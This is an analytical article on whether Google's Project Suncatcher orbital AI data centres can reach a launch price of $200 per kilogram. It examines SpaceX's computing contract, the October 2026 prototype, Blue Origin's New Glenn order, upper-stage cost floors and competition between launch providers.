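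Even at fair prices, Google might have to wait for space on Starship. In its June prospectus, SpaceX said it expected to use the rocket to launch its new Starlink broadband satellites from late 2026 and a new generation of mobile-phone satellites from 2027. Its AI satellites could follow as early as 2028. Unless Starship's launch rate grows very quickly, Google would be competing with all three for space. This is another reason to doubt that Google was relying on Starship for its next few launches.

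### The computing contract is a separate deal

On 5 June, less than four weeks after the launch talks became public, SpaceX disclosed a much larger agreement with Google. It covers computers on Earth. Google will pay $920 million a month for access to about 110,000 Nvidia chips, with lower payments while SpaceX brings them into service, according to CGTN (2026). The full payments run from October 2026 to June 2029, as Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported, and add up to about $30 billion. (The $38.7 billion in the Straits Times' headline is in Singapore dollars.)

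A Google Cloud spokesperson called the contract "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, the company's AI agent platform. The contract therefore addresses a current shortage of computers, while Suncatcher is a research project for the 2030s. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, and the published terms don't mention launches.

Google's launch business would be small for SpaceX at this stage compared with the contract. A single monthly payment would buy 12 Falcon 9 launches at list price, and in less than five months Google will pay SpaceX more than the division that sells launches earned in all of 2025. That may give Google some influence when it negotiates for rockets, although neither company has linked the contract to launches.

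The agreement also shows how far orbital computing has to go. The Nvidia chips may use well over 100 megawatts, according to the Straits Times, and SpaceX agreed to provide this much capacity on the ground within four months. Putting 100 megawatts of computing into orbit would take about 4,140 tonnes of satellites in Tim Harper's reference design. That is roughly 250 Falcon 9 flights, about 1.5 times as many as SpaceX's Falcon rockets made in 2025.

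### The October prototype

Google launched its first Suncatcher satellite on 1 October 2026. Planet built it with Google, and it flew on Transporter-18, one of SpaceX's shared Falcon 9 flights (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*).

*Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026) describes the satellite as about the size of a refrigerator. *Google's AI Satellite Prototype Launches on SpaceX October 1* (The News International, 2026) reports that it carries four TPUs. Google wants to know whether the chips can withstand launch vibration and then the "radiation and thermal extremes of space". The experiments should last about a year. By 10 October, Google said the satellite was operating as expected.

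The radiation test will extend the earlier proton-beam work by exposing the chips to the mixture of particles found in orbit. Heat may be the harder problem. The satellite uses heat pipes and radiators, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the chips will run for only 15 minutes at a time before they have to cool down. A commercial satellite would have to do much better, because if its chips could run for only 15 minutes of each 95-minute orbit, an operator would need more than six times as many satellites to do the same work.

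A single satellite can't test some of Suncatcher's most unusual features, such as dozens of satellites flying close together and exchanging data by laser. Google originally planned two prototypes, so a second satellite may follow.

The test did not require Starship, and its launch provides no evidence about whether $200 per kilogram is achievable. At SpaceX's published rate for shared flights, Google would have paid about $7,000 per kilogram, or 35 times the threshold. The actual price is not public, but it reflects today's market for small satellites rather than the cost of launching thousands of tonnes on a fully reusable rocket.

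The results could still affect how cheap launches need to be, because they will help show how much shielding, cooling and spare capacity each satellite has to carry. Four chips are too few to estimate failure rates across a fleet reliably, but testing them could reveal a serious design problem.

A few weeks after the prototype launched, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data centre energy, said that data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on Earth, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. Her figure is far above BCG's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times for today, and may describe small early systems. Either way, one successful test launch is little reason to think Google expects to save money in orbit soon.

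### No larger SpaceX launch order so far

By early December 2026, neither Google nor SpaceX had announced another launch contract for Suncatcher. The talks may have ended without a deal or may be continuing in private. The shared flight in October may also have been all Google wanted from SpaceX for now.

According to the Milwaukee Sun's *Google eyes more SpaceX computing capacity, Musk says*, Musk said on 28 November that Google was interested in renting more capacity from SpaceX, but he gave no details. Popa (2026) also reported in *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* that any new rental would be on top of the $920 million a month. These computers would also be on the ground. SpaceX plans to spend more than $74 billion on new computing facilities in Texas and Arizona.

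## Can Google reach the threshold without Starship?

Google can test Suncatcher without Starship, and in November 2026 it ordered a launch from Blue Origin to do so. Reaching the threshold of $200 per kilogram is much harder. New Glenn, the rocket Google chose, discards its upper stage on every flight, and building a replacement may cost more than $200 for each kilogram of payload. Google would probably need Starship or another large rocket that reuses both stages to reach the threshold.

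### What Google ordered

On 19 November, Beals announced that Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, would provide Suncatcher's first heavy-lift launch. According to The Express Tribune's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026), the flight is due in the first quarter of 2029 and will carry several satellites, each with about as much computing capacity as a rack of servers in a conventional data centre. They will go into sun-synchronous orbit, as in Google's study. Blue Origin did not disclose the number of satellites or the contract's value, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026).

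The news coverage doesn't explain why Google chose New Glenn. Jordan Charles, who runs the New Glenn programme, spoke of examining the potential of space-based computing, and Beals called the dedicated launch a milestone. Some likely reasons are practical. Starship has flown only from Texas, where it has no direct route to the orbit Suncatcher needs. New Glenn also has an ordinary nose fairing, while Starship releases satellites one by one through a slot in its side, which SpaceX designed for its flat Starlinks. Jones and colleagues expect other customers to have to copy that shape or invest in a different dispenser.

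The reports mention no exclusivity clause, and Google's phrase "our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch" suggests that it expects to buy more. Google had also discussed future launches with SpaceX in May, so a later batch could still fly on Starship.

### What New Glenn can carry

The current New Glenn can lift 45 tonnes to low Earth orbit, Wall (2026) reports in Space.com's *Blue Origin announces 3rd stage for its powerful New Glenn rocket*. That is nearly three times the weight of a typical Falcon 9 load of Starlink satellites. The booster lands on a ship at sea, and Blue Origin built it for at least 25 flights. The seven-metre-wide fairing has twice the volume of fairings on five-metre-class rockets such as Falcon.

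Blue Origin is also developing a larger version of New Glenn, the 9x4, with nine booster engines and four upper-stage engines, compared with seven and two on the current version. It would lift 70 tonnes. Jones and colleagues put its fairing volume at 821 cubic metres, compared with 170 for Falcon Heavy and 1,000 for Starship. Blue Origin announced a third stage in November, but it is for missions to high orbits and the Moon, so it won't help Suncatcher.

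The larger New Glenn's extra volume avoids Falcon Heavy's shortage of room. If 29 Starlinks roughly fill a Falcon fairing, they pack at about 98 kg per cubic metre. At that density, 70 tonnes of satellites would take up about 710 cubic metres, so New Glenn would reach its weight limit before it ran out of room. Google could therefore use nearly all the capacity it paid for, provided its satellites packed as densely as Starlinks.

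New Glenn's record is short and mixed. It first flew in January 2025. That November, it sent two NASA spacecraft towards Mars, and Blue Origin landed the booster. The third flight, in April 2026, reused a booster for the first time but left a communications satellite in the wrong orbit, as Bloomberg's *Blue Origin Launches New Glenn, Suffers Issue Deploying Craft* (2026) reported, and the satellite was a total loss.

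New Glenn then exploded on the pad during an engine test on 28 May. Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, blamed the main oxygen valve on one of the booster's engines, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026). The company hoped to fly again by the end of 2026, but repairs have been slow and it now targets January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026).

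This still leaves two years before Google's launch, which should be enough time to fix a valve and rebuild a pad. It is less certain whether Blue Origin can build and fly enough rockets. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, had already raised this doubt in *How Important Is Blue Origin's Second New Glenn Launch?* (2025). Amazon has booked as many as 27 New Glenn launches for its broadband satellites, and Blue Origin sold two more to EnduroSat, a satellite manufacturer, less than a week after the Google deal. Blue Origin plans extra launch pads in Florida and an "aggressive increase" in its flight rate, according to Spaceflight Now (2026), but so far it has made only three flights in two years.

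### New Glenn's price per kilogram

There is little public information about New Glenn's price. Wikipedia's *New Glenn* article lists $68 million to $110 million per launch, or $1,510 to $2,440 per kilogram for a full load of 45 tonnes. If Blue Origin sold launches of the larger version for the same amount, the price would be $970 to $1,570 per kilogram, although a bigger rocket will presumably cost more.

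NASA paid much less, about $20 million for the Mars launch, according to *Rocket Report*, a space industry newsletter. In return, it accepted several delays and an uncertified rocket on its second flight. A company with a new rocket to prove may well offer a discount that it would not repeat for hundreds of launches. Even at $20 million, launching a full 45 tonnes would cost $444 per kilogram, more than twice Google's threshold.

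Google may pay far more per kilogram than any of these figures in 2029. A conventional server rack uses roughly 10 kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips can use 100 or more. At the 41 kg per kilowatt of computing in Tim Harper's reference design, ten satellites carrying one rack each would weigh about 4 tonnes with conventional racks and 41 tonnes with 100-kilowatt AI racks. If the launch price were $68 million, Google would pay about $17,000 per kilogram for the lighter batch and $1,700 for the heavier one. Neither price would matter much for an experiment to find out whether the satellites work.

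### Why the upper stage sets a floor

At $200 per kilogram, Blue Origin could charge only $9 million for a fully loaded New Glenn launch, or $14 million for the larger version. That would have to cover a new upper stage, a share of the booster's cost, refurbishment, propellant, staff and any profit.

Reusing the booster more often soon stops helping. Suppose a booster costs $50 million to build. Spread over 25 flights, it adds $2 million to each, or $44 per kilogram at 45 tonnes. Flying it 100 times would save another $33 per kilogram. But Blue Origin would still have to build an upper stage for every launch, so the cost can never fall below:

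minimum launch cost per kg = cost of a new upper stage ÷ payload

Blue Origin has not published the cost of the stage, so the table shows the floor for a range of possible costs, assuming everything else is free.

| Cost of a new upper stage | Current New Glenn, 45 t ($/kg) | Larger New Glenn, 70 t ($/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 111 | 71 |
| $10 million | 222 | 143 |
| $15 million | 333 | 214 |
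| $20 million | 444 | 286 |
| $30 million | 667 | 429 |

Falcon 9 is the best guide to which row is realistic. SpaceX reportedly spends $15 million on an entire flight, including a new single-engine upper stage, and has had hundreds of flights to reduce that cost. New Glenn's upper stage is much bigger, has two engines and burns liquid hydrogen, which is harder to handle than Falcon's kerosene. Even if Blue Origin could launch New Glenn for $15 million in total, it would spend $333 per kilogram with the current rocket and $214 with the larger one. Both are above the threshold before any profit. At a 50 per cent margin, the prices would be $667 and $429.

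Mass production could lower the floor. At the 20 per cent learning rate in Google's forecast, if the tenth upper stage cost $20 million, the 740th would cost $5 million. On the larger New Glenn, a $5 million stage would add $71 per kilogram, leaving $129 for everything else, which makes $200 conceivable. But Blue Origin would have to average about 80 launches a year from 2027 to 2035 to reach the 740th stage. A 20 per cent rate is also optimistic for a single family of rockets, given the 8 per cent that Terzi and Nicoli found.

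Blue Origin could also try to recover the upper stage, as it considered doing in an earlier effort called Project Jarvis, but Jones and colleagues list only the first stage of the larger New Glenn as reusable. Recovery would also reduce the payload, because an upper stage goes all the way to orbit and every kilogram of heat shield, landing gear and landing propellant replaces a kilogram of cargo. By their figures, recovering Starship's upper stage reduces its payload from 250 tonnes to 150. If the larger New Glenn lost the same share, it would carry 42 tonnes, and a launch at $200 per kilogram would sell for $8.4 million.

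New Glenn comes closer to meeting a looser standard, which is to match the most expensive electricity in Google's comparison. For a satellite with a Starlink's ratio of mass to power, that requires a launch price of $740 per kilogram. A full launch of the larger New Glenn would then have to sell for $52 million, about a quarter less than the bottom of Wikipedia's range. Blue Origin might well manage that in the 2030s. In a narrow sense, Google could then launch a kilowatt for no more than some American data centres pay for electricity. But matching the most expensive power is a weak reason to build in orbit, and matching the cheapest would require a launch price of $9.8 million.

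### Smaller rockets and Chinese ones

Stoke Space, an American start-up, is developing Nova, which would reuse both stages and so avoid the floor. Rocket Lab's Neutron would reuse its booster and fairing. Neither has flown, and both companies now aim for a first launch in 2027, Space.com reports.

There isn't enough evidence to estimate a mature price for Nova or Neutron, but their small size is a problem. Nova is designed to carry about 3 tonnes with full reuse, so at $200 per kilogram a launch would bring in about $600,000. Neutron would carry 13 tonnes and bring in $2.6 million, out of which Rocket Lab would have to pay for a new upper stage. Many launch costs, such as the control room, safety checks and pad crew, don't shrink in proportion to the rocket. Small rockets can make good money from customers who want a particular orbit on a particular date, but they are unlikely to be the cheapest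 way to launch thousands of tonnes.

China is developing rockets of the right size. According to Jones and colleagues, Long March 9 would carry 150 tonnes, with partial reuse planned, and Long March 10 would carry about 70 tonnes, with partial reuse under study. They give no price for either rocket.

US law bars American satellites, and foreign satellites with controlled American parts, from launching in China or on Chinese rockets unless the president grants a waiver. A waiver for Google's satellites seems very unlikely because they would carry advanced AI chips, and Washington also restricts exports of such chips to China. Cheap Chinese launches could still lead SpaceX to lower its prices somewhat for customers in other countries, but it would have no need to offer those prices to an American company that can't switch.

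### How far competition could lower the price

Google's study predicts that rivals will erode SpaceX's margins, which in principle could lower prices as much as a better rocket would. Cutting the margin from 75 per cent to 50 per cent halves the price, as would halving the cost of a launch. If Starship carried 100 tonnes and SpaceX used each vehicle ten times, the cost might be about $115 per kilogram. SpaceX would then charge $460 at a 75 per cent margin and $230 at 50 per cent.

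Some people in the industry expect this pressure soon. Jones and colleagues quote a space economist who thinks New Glenn will "reshuffle the cards and drive down launch prices". But SpaceX raised Falcon 9's list price from $70 million to $74 million in 2026, the year after New Glenn's first flight. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because New Glenn has flown just three times and can't take much business from Falcon 9, which flies about three times a week.

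The bigger problem is that a rival pushes SpaceX's price down only to about the lowest price the rival can profitably charge. If Blue Origin needs $1,000 per kilogram to make a profit, SpaceX can win Google's business at $900, even if launching on Starship costs it $58 per kilogram. SpaceX would keep a margin of about 94 per cent, and a cheaper Starship would increase that profit while barely lowering Google's price.

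Competition alone could push the price to $200 only if a second company could launch for less than that, which probably requires a second large, fully reusable rocket. Without one, Google would depend on SpaceX deciding that it could earn more from many cheap launches than from a few expensive ones. SpaceX may well decide that, but because of demand for launches rather than competition from New Glenn.

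Bezos could change this by selling launches at a loss. He has been Blue Origin's main source of money, according to Jones and colleagues, so the company can take losses that an ordinary launch business could not. If the larger New Glenn cost $50 million to launch and Google paid $14 million, Blue Origin would lose $36 million per flight. It could afford one such flight, but launching a gigawatt of Starlink-like satellites would take about 290, for a total loss of more than $10 billion. Google could reasonably count on a subsidy for a few early batches of satellites, but not for a fleet.

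New Glenn is still useful to Google in negotiations. It sets an upper limit on what SpaceX can charge, and a customer with a flight already booked can wait for a better offer. The order also supports a supplier that might one day build a fully reusable rocket.

### SpaceX's own satellites would compete for space

Even if Starship becomes very cheap, Google can't use it if SpaceX fills it with its own satellites. Quartz (2026) reported that SpaceX had asked regulators for permission to put up to a million satellites in orbit for computing. Elon Musk's figures imply that each would weigh 1.2 tonnes, so a million would weigh 1.2 million tonnes. If each lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch 240,000 tonnes a year just to replace them.

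Launching 240,000 tonnes a year would take 2,400 Starship flights at 100 tonnes each, or 1,200 at 200 tonnes. SpaceX's sites in Texas and Florida could handle 576 flights a year if regulators approved every current proposal. Launching a tenth of that mass would still take 240 flights a year at 100 tonnes each, more than the 145 SpaceX could make under its present Texas limit and its plans for Florida.

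SpaceX probably won't build anywhere near a million satellites soon. Companies often ask regulators for more than they expect to use. Jones and colleagues report that others in the industry doubt the plan is practical and expect opposition from satellite operators and foreign governments. Replacing a million satellites every five years would also require building 200,000 a year, about 20 times the number of Starlinks in orbit in March 2026. If SpaceX couldn't build satellites or buy chips fast enough, it would have spare Starship flights, and Google would be an obvious buyer.

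While flights are scarce, however, SpaceX may earn much more from launching computers than from selling space to Google. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year, for computers on the ground. If those computers use 200 megawatts, SpaceX collects about $55,000 a year per kilowatt. If it could charge the same in orbit, on a satellite like Harper's reference design, it would have about $242,000 per kilowatt left over five years after paying about $26,000 for the computer hardware and $8,000 for the spacecraft. That is about $5,900 per kilogram launched, compared with the $200 that Google wants to pay.

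This calculation overstates what SpaceX would earn, because it leaves out operating costs, failed chips and idle time, and uses rents charged during a shortage of computers, when they are high. But even if rents fell by 80 per cent, SpaceX would still have about $520 per kilogram left. A flight costs SpaceX the same whoever owns the cargo, so carrying Google's satellites for $200 per kilogram would be less profitable than launching its own until Starship had more capacity than SpaceX could use.

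SpaceX's plans could help Google in the longer run. Musk has called the proposed computing fleet a "forcing function" for Starship, meaning it would push SpaceX to fly the rocket often. Frequent flights should lower launch costs and show whether the vehicles last. Google would benefit once SpaceX has spare flights, but Google can't know when that will be.

Google would face the same conflict of interest if it bought launches from Blue Origin. In March 2026, Blue Origin applied to launch up to 51,600 computing satellites of its own under the name Project Sunrise, according to SpaceNews (2026). If these satellites also weighed 1.2 tonnes each, launching them all over five years would take about 177 flights a year of the larger version of New Glenn, which has not yet flown.
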